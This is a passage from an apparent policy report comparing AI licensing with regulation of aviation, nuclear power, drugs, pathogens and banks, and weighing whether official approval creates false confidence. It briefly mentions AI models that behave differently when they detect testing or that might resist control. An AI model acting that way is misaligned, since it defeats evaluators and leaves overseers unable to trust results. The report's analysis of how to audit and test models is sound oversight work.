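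Fewer small incidents would not necessarily mean a smaller chance of catastrophe, because a developer could train a model out of the habits that reviewers look for and leave more dangerous ones in place. Researchers could partly address this problem by planting harmless faults, such as a simulated break-in or a deliberately disabled monitor, and recording how many the developer and its verifier caught. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal, in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it.

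All of this counting would have to begin before the new rules took effect, to provide a baseline for later results. The FRONTIER Act allows up to a year between the licensing of the first available verifier and the duty to hire one, which would be a good time to start.

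## How regulators of aviation, nuclear power, drugs, pathogens and finance compare

Advocates of AI regulation usually point to an existing agency as a model. Amodei's June proposal copied the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Hassabis chose FINRA, and ARI borrowed from the Federal Reserve's supervision of large banks. Anderljung and colleagues cited the rules for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. Opponents more often cite the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which works alongside the industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). These bodies' powers vary widely, but in most of these industries the companies do much of the testing themselves.

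| Body | Who tests | Who pays | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | Manufacturers, partly through employees who act for the FAA | Mostly taxes on air travel | A new design, a factory's output or a whole fleet |
| NRC | Reactor owners, with NRC inspectors at each plant | Mostly fees from the industry | Building or running a reactor |
| INPO | Visiting teams that include engineers from other plants | Power companies | Nothing directly |
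| FDA (drugs) | Drug companies, whose data the FDA reviews | Taxes and industry fees | Human trials and sales |
| Federal Select Agent Program | Laboratories, with visits from government inspectors | Taxes | A laboratory's work with listed pathogens |
| Federal Reserve | Banks' own risk managers and Federal Reserve examiners | Its own income, plus fees from the largest banks | A bank's growth, mergers or risky activities |
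| FINRA | FINRA examiners | Brokers | A broker's right to do business |

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Flying on US airlines is extremely safe. In May 2019 the FAA's acting head counted one passenger death in ten years and about 90 million flights. That figure left out two crashes abroad of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people. The FAA had approved the aircraft in March 2017. The most detailed official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

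The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees, who stay on the company's payroll, to do checks on its behalf. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 approval tasks for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91 tasks.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The software used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors, so a fault in that sensor could trigger it in normal flight.

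In a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the situation "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. At least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test. House investigators found no evidence that any of them told the agency, and no rule required them to.

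Boeing had a financial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for the MAX, a discount that could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might bring more scrutiny and training. A Boeing employee acting for the FAA approved of this plan. In March 2016 Boeing's managers gave MCAS more power to move part of the tail at low speeds. Hours later, the company asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and FAA officials agreed without knowing about the redesign.

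The first Boeing 737 MAX crash was in Indonesia in October 2018. In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or an average of one every two years if that life was 30 years. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash was in Ethiopia in March 2019. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

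Stricter enforcement of the existing rules would probably not have prevented the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the flight-control software MCAS until after the first crash, and its guidance was poorly suited to new technology in old designs. The audit also found that the delegation system did not give enough independence to the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of those who replied said they had felt "undue pressure".

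The Senate Commerce Committee, then under a Republican chairman, found that even after the crashes, Boeing improperly influenced simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reported that auditors thought the FAA's reforms had not gone far enough. An expert panel later made 53 recommendations about delegation, 44 of them to Boeing, and the FAA accepted them all (*Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations*, 2024).

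The FRONTIER Act would avoid some of these problems because its verifiers would work for a separate company and report directly to the government. But a developer could still describe an important change as a small one, as Boeing did, unless the government decides which changes a developer has to report.

### Silicon Valley Bank

The FAA did not know enough about MCAS. The Federal Reserve's examiners knew about many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems but took too long to make the bank fix them.

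Silicon Valley Bank served technology startups, and its assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021 as its customers deposited money from investors. It put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94% of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on the sale of some bonds. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and California's banking regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

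Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, ordered a review three days later. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's directors and managers first. It also concluded that its own examiners had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as the bank grew and had not done enough to get it to fix the ones they found.

The Federal Reserve issued 54 findings against Silicon Valley Bank's parent company from 2019 onwards, and 31 were still open at the end of 2022, about three times the average for similar banks. In November 2021, examiners considered lowering the company's governance rating. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* describes how officials in Washington instead waived that year's rating so that the examiners could gather more support for a downgrade. The examiners sent three urgent findings about governance and risk management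 on 31 May 2022 and lowered the rating that August. They then began drafting a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement in which the bank would have promised changes. They had not finished it when the bank failed, 16 months after they first considered a downgrade.

In April 2022 the bank managers' own model showed that the bank was taking more interest-rate risk than its policy allowed. The managers changed the model's assumptions, and the risk appeared to fall even though the bank still held the same bonds. An AI developer could similarly rewrite its safety framework after a model fails a test. ARI's rule against weakening a framework is meant to prevent this.

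The reasons the Federal Reserve gave for the delay included a shortage of staff for this bank, slow application of stricter standards as the bank grew, and a habit of seeking consensus and more evidence while the bank's condition worsened. It also blamed a change in policy after Congress loosened the rules for mid-sized banks in 2018. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* rejects this last explanation and points to inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest rate rises. Rising rates certainly triggered the failure, but most other banks survived them. The slow response is harder to dispute, because the Federal Reserve was criticising its own staff.

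The FRONTIER Act would give a developer 14 days to explain how it would fix a problem, but would set no general deadline for fixing it. Silicon Valley Bank's case suggests that the deadline for the fix matters more. A regulator could also automatically restrict a developer whose fix is overdue. The Federal Reserve did something similar in 2018, after Wells Fargo's fake accounts scandal, when it barred the bank from growing until it had improved its controls, a restriction that lasted until June 2025. The equivalent for AI would be a limit on the computing power a developer could use for training until it had fixed its safeguards.

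### Live anthrax and an offshore bank

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates about 230 organisations whose laboratories hold dangerous pathogens or toxins, such as anthrax and Ebola. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run it. Laboratories must register and accept inspections, and the FBI checks the background of anyone who will have access to the pathogens or toxins. The programme can also stop work with listed pathogens, as it did in July 2019 at the US Army's main infectious disease laboratory, partly because of problems with how the laboratory decontaminated its wastewater.

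Its rules do not cover dead samples, which researchers need to develop vaccines and detectors. Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, irradiated anthrax spores to kill them and sent them to other laboratories as harmless material. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland grew live anthrax from one of these samples. A Pentagon review that July found live spores in 17 of the 33 Dugway batches tested. Dugway had sent live anthrax to 86 laboratories over about a decade, and later searches found more. Nobody is known to have fallen ill.

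Dugway's staff had checked their work by trying to grow anthrax from a small part of each batch, which can miss surviving spores. For example, if 20 spores survived at random places in a batch and staff tested 5% of it, the chance of missing all 20 would be 0.95^20, or about 36%. The Pentagon also found no agreed standard for how much radiation to use or how to check the result.

The regulator had missed earlier warnings. In 2014 a laboratory at the CDC itself failed to kill anthrax samples properly, which may have exposed dozens of workers. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office reported that the programme knew of 10 cases of incomplete killing between 2003 and 2015, and that auditors had found 11 more. The programme had missed these partly because its reporting form had no question about this kind of accident. The auditors later criticised the programme for overseeing laboratories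 that belonged to its own parent agencies. In 2017 the government began requiring laboratories to prove that their killing methods worked.

This is a warning for AI laws that exempt supposedly harmless models. A developer might remove dangerous knowledge from a model, or train it to refuse dangerous requests, and then publish the weights. If the method does not work, or users can reverse it, the developer has released a dangerous model under an exemption meant for harmless ones. Such an exemption needs its own test, and someone other than the developer should check the result.

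FINRA missed a large fraud for a similar reason. Allen Stanford's American brokerage firm sold about $7 billion of certificates of deposit from Stanford's own bank in Antigua. The bank paid earlier customers with later customers' money. A committee of FINRA's board reported in 2009 that FINRA's predecessor had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. The predecessor's staff did not investigate fully, partly because they doubted that the offshore certificates counted as securities under American law and so fell within its authority.

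Government supervision did not make up for this. The SEC's inspector general found that SEC examiners in Texas had suspected since 1997 that Stanford was running a Ponzi scheme, but the SEC did not stop it until 2009. Hassabis's standards body would also work under federal supervision, so both the body and its supervisor could ignore a warning if each thought it concerned something outside the rules. A good law would let examiners follow a danger into a developer's subsidiaries, contractors and foreign data centres.

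### Did the NRC make nuclear power safe or scarce?

Critics accuse the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of regulating nuclear power so strictly that the industry stopped growing. Congress created the commission in 1974 because its predecessor had both promoted and regulated the industry.

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a second check. Its teams visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The grades are confidential, but insurers use them to set premiums, and chief executives see how their plants compare with others. INPO can't close a plant. It had repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut it in March 1987, when inspectors learned that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board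 that management was to blame, and the company's two top executives soon left. INPO's criticism became much more effective once the government had closed the plant.

Supporters of this double system point out that no accident at an American commercial reactor is known to have killed a member of the public through radiation. Plants also became more reliable, producing less than 60% of their maximum possible output around 1980 and about 90% since the early 2000s. This shows that strict rules did not stop existing plants from improving, though it does not prove that regulation worked, since companies also had a financial reason to keep their reactors running.

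The NRC has also been too lenient at times. In late 2001 it let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio delay an inspection for cracks by several weeks. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving a lining less than half an inch thick. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had strongly influenced the decision.

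The first evidence for calling nuclear power "scarce" under the NRC is that the agency approved no new reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012. It approved four in 2012, but the owners of two in South Carolina abandoned them during construction. The other two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, started operating in 2023 and 2024 at a total cost of more than $30 billion. NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, says it spent $500 million to get a design approved, and the technical review took more than three years.

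Critics add that the NRC considers the danger from a reactor but not from the power source that would be used instead. Markandya and Wilkinson estimated in 2007 that air pollution from coal power in Europe killed about 24.5 people per terawatt-hour. A one-gigawatt reactor running 90% of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. If coal supplied that power during a one-year delay, it would cause about 190 deaths by that estimate. The number would be lower for cleaner coal plants and far lower for wind.

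Companies also stopped building reactors for reasons other than the NRC. Electricity demand grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1974, including some ordered years before Three Mile Island. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) attributed more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as supervising workers. They found that safety rules explained only part of the increase in the cost of containment buildings. France and Finland, which have different regulators, have also built reactors many years late and far over budget. NuScale got its approval, but its first project was cancelled in 2023 because the power had become too expensive.

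An accident can also make nuclear power scarce. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Japan shut down all its reactors and Germany decided to close its own. The NRC probably made American reactors both safer and more expensive, but nobody has separated its effect on construction from the effects of weak demand and poor management. Congress and the president have recently sided more with the critics. Congress passed a law in 2024 directing the commission not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily, and a 2025 executive order called for decisions on new reactors within 18 months.

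Cost would be a smaller problem for frontier AI than for nuclear power, since NuScale's $500 million is less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. But delays would do much more harm. Several newer generations of models would appear before a three-year review finished, so an AI regulator as slow as the NRC would in effect ban new models.

### When approval suits a product

The FDA is the most common model for AI licensing, and its best-known success was keeping thalidomide off the US market. A company applied to sell the drug in 1960, but Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking for better safety data until doctors abroad discovered that it caused severe birth defects. However, the company had already given more than 2.5 million tablets to American doctors for what it called research, and at least 17 affected children were born in the United States. The FDA's power over sales did not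 protect people who took the unapproved drug, just as power over AI releases would not cover models that a developer uses internally.

*An FDA for AI* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as required testing combined with a regulator's power to block a product based on the results. This combination gives companies an incentive to test more than they otherwise would. Drug companies also want to stay on good terms with the agency because it will judge the products they have in development. AI developers release models much more often than companies release drugs, so their incentive to stay on good terms with a regulator should be stronger.

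Fines don't have the same effect. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that rich technology companies treat them as a budget item, whereas a drug company cannot sell a drug until it has produced evidence. The FDA's record supports this, because companies are much slower to produce evidence once a drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research.

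Approval also depends on conditions that frontier AI only partly meets. One is that the regulator knows what the product is. A drug is a particular molecule, so data from thousands of patients all concern the same product. Users and other companies can change an AI model by training it further or connecting it to new tools, and it is hard to say when the result counts as a new product.

The tests also have to measure the danger. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage. They also know how to detect it and roughly how to estimate its probability from a large trial. AI experts can name some possible disasters but cannot estimate their probabilities, and there may be others nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to financial regulators' failure to include a large enough fall in house prices in the stress tests they ran before the 2008 crisis.

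Finally, the regulator has to be able to see what companies are doing. Doctors, pharmacists and insurers make it hard to sell an unapproved drug openly, but AI has no equivalent professions. Somebody could also steal an unreleased model and use it, whereas an abandoned drug usually goes unused. However, training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre operators could notice it, and few companies can afford it.

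Carpenter and Ezell concluded that the conditions for approving frontier models might not exist yet, but that better tests and experience with lighter rules could create them. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to approval, though it too lists reforms governments should pursue first. The Cato Institute, like ARI, complains that American officials began vetting models in 2026 without a clear standard for passing.

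Examiners can measure whether a model breaks into a test network, but they have no comparable test for whether it will resist control in a situation it has never faced. A regulator could therefore make approval depend on a hacking test well before it had a reliable passing standard for loss of control. For that danger, it would have to rely more on inspecting the developer's monitoring and security.

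### What transfers to frontier AI

The table shows how frontier AI compares with the other industries.

| Field | Number of firms | Speed of product change | Maturity of tests | Can officials recall the product? | Are failures visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Very few makers of large airliners | Designs last for decades | High, but weaker for new software | Yes, by grounding it | Crashes are obvious |
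| Nuclear power | A few dozen reactor owners | Reactors last for decades | High | They can close a reactor but not undo a leak | Accidents usually are; corrosion may not be |
| Drugs | Hundreds | An approved molecule stays the same | High | Yes, except doses already taken | Rare side effects can look like ordinary illness |
| Pathogens | About 230 organisations | Slow | Mixed | Only if the pathogen has not spread | Often not until someone tests or falls ill |
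| Banks | Thousands, about 30 of them very large | Risks can change daily | Good for familiar risks | They can close a bank, but the losses remain | Bad loans appear in the accounts, sometimes late |
| Brokers | More than 3,000 | New products every year | Good for accounts, weaker for fraud | They can expel a firm, but the money may be gone | Fraud can stay hidden for years |
| Frontier AI | A handful | New models every few months | Low, but better for hacking | Yes on the developer's servers; no once the weights spread | Often not, even to the developer |

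No single agency is a good model for regulating frontier AI. The industry has as few firms as the airliner industry, but its products change more like a bank's investments. Bank supervision is probably the best starting point because examiners follow the company continuously and do not have to begin again with every new product. It also takes a lot of people. Carpenter and Ezell report that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. An AI regulator would need far fewer examiners because it would oversee a handful of developers, but each examiner would need rarer skills.

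The FDA's rule that companies must produce the evidence also transfers well to AI, as does its control over early trials, which Congress strengthened after thalidomide. The AI equivalent of an early trial is use by the developer's own staff. The FDA's reliance on a fixed product does not transfer. An AI regulator would need to list the changes that require new tests, such as a large increase in training or new access to other computers, and revise the list often.

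Aviation has a separate accident investigator, which most AI proposals lack. The National Transportation Safety Board does not approve aircraft, so it can criticise the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does. After a battery fire on a Boeing 787 in 2013, the board found that Boeing's safety assessment was incomplete and that the FAA had failed to notice. An AI regulator that investigated an accident involving a model it had approved would be reviewing its own decision.

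INPO would be harder to copy. Its members tell each other about their mistakes partly because an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, and AI developers face the same risk. But when power companies founded INPO, most had regional monopolies and lost nothing by helping another company run its reactors better. AI developers compete for the same customers and would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers inspect their systems.

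The FAA can ground a fleet of aircraft, but an AI regulator could do the equivalent with a model only while the developer controls the weights. Officials would have to do more of their checking before the weights spread, so a developer that wants to publish weights should face stricter tests than one that keeps them on its own servers.

Most of these agencies also gained their powers gradually. The 1906 food and drug law let officials act against bad medicines already on sale, but did not let them require approval before sale. Congress added safety reviews in 1938, after a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. Carpenter and Ezell generally favour learning from experience in this way, but they acknowledge that it could fail for the most severe AI risks, because a society might not recover well enough from the first disaster to use what it learned.

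## Does official approval create false confidence?

A regulator that approves AI models keeps some dangerous ones off the market, but it also changes how people treat the models that pass. A hospital that would have spent months checking a model may connect it to patient records within a week, because the government has already tested it. The hospital's insurer may ask fewer questions, and the developer's investors may stop asking about safety. The developer may drop any test the law does not require. If the official test missed a danger, the model reaches more people, with fewer precautions, than it would have without approval. Airlines trusted the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX in this way, and investors trusted credit ratings before 2008.

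Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, opposed an approval scheme that the Trump administration was considering in May, arguing that certifying a language model as safe would provide "at most a false sense of security". Lyons thinks language models are too unpredictable to certify, and pointed to hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. These persist even though developers have full access to their own models and have worked hard to prevent them.

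"At most" overstates the point, because Lyons also accepted that certification can reduce some risks. Whether approval does more good than harm depends on how many dangerous models the test catches and how much less careful approval makes people.

### What people think approval means

The best evidence on how the public interprets official approval comes from medicine. Schwartz and Woloshin surveyed 2,944 American adults for *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public* (2011). Of these, 39% believed the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, according to The Dartmouth's *Study finds drug misconceptions* (2011). One in four thought it approves only drugs without serious side effects. Woloshin told CBS News, in *Puzzling pills*, that such people "may expose themselves to more harm than they think".

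Professional training does not remove the confusion. In *Pharmacists’ Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards*, 91% of the pharmacists who answered knew that approval usually means a drug's benefits outweigh its harms, but 83% wrongly thought approval requires clinically significant results, statistically significant results or both. Only 9.6% of the pharmacists invited gave usable answers, so the figures may not hold for the profession.

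For *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty*, Forrest, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 American breast cancer patients. Many understood approval to mean that a drug was safe and effective, while others assumed that it helped most people or beat the standard treatment. Only 41% of the breast cancer uses that the FDA approved over two decades have been followed by evidence of longer survival. Some patients were more sceptical, and one said that approval did not mean a drug would be right for her.

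A misunderstanding does harm only if people act on it, and experiments with AI labels have given mixed results. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) asked 302 people about AI systems for tasks such as diagnosing illness and recommending music. A certification label increased people's trust in the systems and their willingness to use them, especially when the stakes were high. But in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) found almost no effect when they asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance. Participants did not give significantly more money to an automated adviser certified by a reliable agency.

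The reputation of the certifier may explain part of the difference. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect people's trust in an AI system, but did increase it among those who trusted the institution behind the seal. A respected government regulator could therefore create more false confidence than an unknown private verifier using the same test.

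Experience can correct misplaced trust. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the software vendor OwnYourAI of an experiment with 644 people, reports that certification made people about 5% less vigilant before they used an AI system. Once they had used it, the system's reliability mattered much more than its certificate. Tausch and colleagues likewise found that learning whether an investment had succeeded affected trust more than certification did. But experience corrects trust only when faults are common. A model that could help someone build a weapon may answer ordinary questions very well, so everyday use would make people more confident in it.

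### Seat belts and reckless driving

People sometimes take more risks when they feel safer, a tendency researchers call risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman, who also studied the 1962 drug law, made the idea famous in 1975 with a paper on American car safety rules. In the mid to late 1960s, the government had required seat belts, padded instrument panels, impact-absorbing steering columns and other safety features, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*.

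Peltzman asked a research assistant to estimate how many people would have died without the rules. The assistant compared this estimate with the actual death rate and found no benefit, Peltzman recalled in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman thinks you should belt* (2016). Peltzman concluded that drivers had become more reckless, and that extra deaths among people outside the cars had cancelled out the lives saved inside them.

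Other researchers mostly found a smaller effect or none. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) noted that several studies had found large reductions in deaths among car occupants. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) did find some riskier driving, but the protection from the safety devices appeared to far outweigh it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no sign of offsetting.

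Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, analyzed data on seat belt use across the United States. They found that belts reduced deaths, though by significantly less than the federal road safety agency had estimated. They found no significant support for the theory that drivers wearing belts take more risks.

The idea still has some support. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016), people wore an eye tracker attached to either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Those wearing the helmet took more risks in a laboratory test, even though the helmet could not protect them from any of those risks. A literature review in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* found mixed results for both cyclists and drivers.

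The car studies suggest that people usually offset only part of a safety measure's benefit by taking more risks. This is only partly reassuring about AI, because a seat belt still protects a driver who becomes reckless, while a certificate doesn't protect someone using a dangerous model that passed the test. The benefit of approval comes entirely from the models it keeps off the market, so it depends heavily on how many dangerous models the test catches.

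### How much carelessness would cancel the benefit?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous and that an official test passes 95% of the 900 safe ones. The table compares a test that catches 80% of the dangerous models with one that catches only 30%.

| | Catches 80% | Catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models approved | 20 | 70 |
| Safe models approved | 855 | 855 |
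| Chance that an approved model is dangerous | 2.3% | 7.6% |
| Increase in exposure that cancels the benefit | 5-fold | 1.43-fold |

Exposure here means how much harm a dangerous model can do, which depends on how many people use it, what they connect it to and how closely they watch it. Without approval, all 100 dangerous models would be in use. If the better test leaves 20 on the market, approval does net harm only if it makes each of them more than five times as harmful as it would otherwise be. With the weaker test, 70 remain, and the threshold falls to about 1.43 times. For a test that catches a share c of dangerous models, the threshold is 1/(1 − c) times.

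People would have to become extremely careless to cancel the benefit of the better test, but a much smaller increase in carelessness would cancel the benefit of the weaker one. Some of the weaker test's benefit would be lost even if nobody became less careful, because customers of the refused models would move to the 925 approved ones. If total use stayed the same, each approved model would be used about 8% more.

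Carelessness among developers would add to the problem. Suppose developers cut back on their own tests, so that 12% of models are dangerous instead of 10%, and exposure also rises by 20%. With the weaker test, 84 dangerous models would reach the market and do as much harm as 100.8 would have done before exposure rose, so these two modest changes would cancel the whole benefit.

The calculation leaves out the benefits of using AI more. Even with the weaker test, more than 92% of approved models are safe, and people who trust them will get more out of them.

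Wider adoption also increases some dangers more than others. An AI agent with a hidden fault can do more damage if ten times as many power companies install it. But one terrorist with the right model might be enough to start a pandemic, and approval does not increase the number of terrorists. The false-confidence argument is therefore weaker for biological weapons, unless approval also makes the developer less watchful for misuse.

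### Why AI tests may miss dangerous models

Nobody knows what share of dangerous models a real test would catch. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis gives three reasons to doubt test results: benchmarks saturate, results have unreported uncertainty, and systems change after testing.

A benchmark saturates when the best models answer nearly every question correctly. Two models might both score 98% on a test of biology knowledge even though one is far more useful to somebody making a weapon. Examiners then need harder questions, and the experts who can write them are already scarce.

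Uncertainty matters most for rare failures. Suppose an AI agent does something dangerous once in every 1,000 tasks. If examiners give it 100 tasks, there is a 90% chance they will see no failures. They might report a perfect score, and customers who then gave the agent a million tasks would get about 1,000 dangerous failures. It would be more honest to report that 100 clean results are consistent with a failure rate as high as 3%.

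A test also measures a model at only one moment, and developers and customers often change models afterwards. Even if the model stays the same, criminals may find a new way around its safeguards. Models can also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

Mathematical proof can sometimes do better than testing. Tausch and colleagues explain that engineers can sometimes prove a system has a certain property for every possible input, such as that an automated adviser never recommends a risky investment to a customer who has asked for a safe one. But someone first has to define the property precisely, and nobody knows how to write a requirement like "will not help a terrorist" as a formula.

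Some supporters of approval share these doubts. *Certified Safe* calls it unlikely that anyone could draw up an effective certification plan for a particular model without significant advances in testing. This is a reason not to approve a model as "safe" in general.

### Self-regulation can mislead people too

Lyons would rather rely on developers and lawsuits, and notes that Anthropic discovered the dangers of its Mythos model in its own tests and held the model back without a government order. But developers also reassure the public, partly through safety frameworks that commit them to less than a reader might expect.

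*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0%, if the framework did not mention the subject, to 100%, if it covered the subject to the highest possible standard. The criteria were weighted by importance. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20% and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%.

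Developers received some of their lowest scores on the dangers that most worry supporters of regulation. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. Nine developers scored zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10%. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

Many of the promises were also easy to escape. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind added a provision that lets it compare a model's risks with those of competitors' models when making deployment decisions, so a careless competitor could make a dangerous model look acceptable.

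The study scored companies' written commitments, not their conduct, so a low score does not prove that a company is careless. A developer may be more or less careful than its framework requires. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had promised to share test results. The standard was also deliberately demanding. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion would have scored only 54%. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026.

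Even so, the study is a good answer to the claim that false confidence is a problem only with government approval. A company's promise probably reassures people less than official approval does. But if the promise keeps no dangerous models off the market, its break-even increase in exposure is a factor of 1, so any extra exposure it causes is a net loss. This does not answer people who think the public should distrust every frontier model, because they would object to both kinds of reassurance.

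### Saying exactly what approval means

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that certification would give buyers and regulators a useful signal while the law catches up, but acknowledges that it may change little if buyers do not care. A certificate is therefore useful only if it influences buyers, but it creates false confidence if they rely on it too much. The remedy is to make the certificate more accurate.

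A regulator could make its approvals expire. The label that Scharowski and colleagues studied lasts three years, with two audits in that time, but three years would be far too long for frontier AI. Approvals could instead last six months, or less if the developer makes a major change. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) goes further and recommends continuous checks that update automatically as systems change.

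Expiry dates help only if officials repeat the checks properly. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of university students who used human-checked AI study materials, warns that people can keep trusting a label after the checks have become cursory. This is more likely when the amount of material grows faster than the time available to check it. The study recommends recording what was checked, by whom and when. A frontier regulator could publish the same information with each approval, including the model version and the tools it had during the tests.

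The regulator could also publish how often its tests miss dangerous models. A bank that thinks an official test catches 80% of them could use an approved model about 4.4 times as much as an untested one without increasing its expected losses. If the test catches only 30%, that otherwise sensible decision would raise the bank's expected losses to about 3.3 times their previous level.

To measure the error rate, researchers could secretly give examiners models with planted faults. The test would need many models. If examiners caught 16 out of 20, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 56% and 94%, and the break-even increase in exposure could be from about 2.3-fold to 17-fold. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones, so the published rate should come with that warning.

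A third remedy is to publish findings instead of a pass mark. A report might say that a model failed to break into a well-defended company network in 200 attempts, but that nobody tested it with a human expert's help. *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes that auditors use a scale of assurance levels to state how much confidence their evidence supports. For now, it recommends only the first level for frontier AI as a whole and the second for the leading part of the industry.

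Some evidence suggests that explanations help. In a randomised trial, Schwartz and Woloshin found that short explanations of what was uncertain about a drug led people to make better choices, and that they worked just as well without telling people what to do. Several patients Forrest and colleagues interviewed asked for this kind of information, including who a drug had helped and who it had not.

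Warnings may have less effect once people are already using a system. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a real personal dilemma with an AI system that tended to agree with them. Explicit warnings made them trust the system slightly less but barely changed how much its advice influenced them. Detailed findings would therefore probably be more useful to a bank's security team than to someone chatting with a model at home.

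Licensing a model inevitably implies some kind of approval, because customers can see that the government let it onto the market. This is already a problem in the United States, where the White House refuses to publish the framework it uses to vet models, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Customers cannot tell what a model had to do to be released, so they may assume that approval means more than it does. Congress could at least stop developers from advertising approval as proof of safety. American securities law similarly forbids sellers to claim that the SEC has approved the merits of an investment.

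### What would settle the matter

The most useful evidence would be estimates of how much approval increases exposure and what share of dangerous models the tests catch. Planted faults could help estimate that share. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) offer a good method for estimating the effect on exposure. They created a simulated market for AI products, varied how many of the systems were poor and how much information buyers got, and compared people's choices with those of a perfectly rational buyer.

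A similar experiment could recruit managers who buy AI for their companies. One group would learn that a model had official approval, another would read the detailed findings, and a third would get neither. Researchers would record how much access each manager gave the model and which safety checks they kept. If 20% of managers would normally let an AI agent act without human supervision, a 1.43-fold increase would bring that to about 29%. Researchers would need only about 390 managers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

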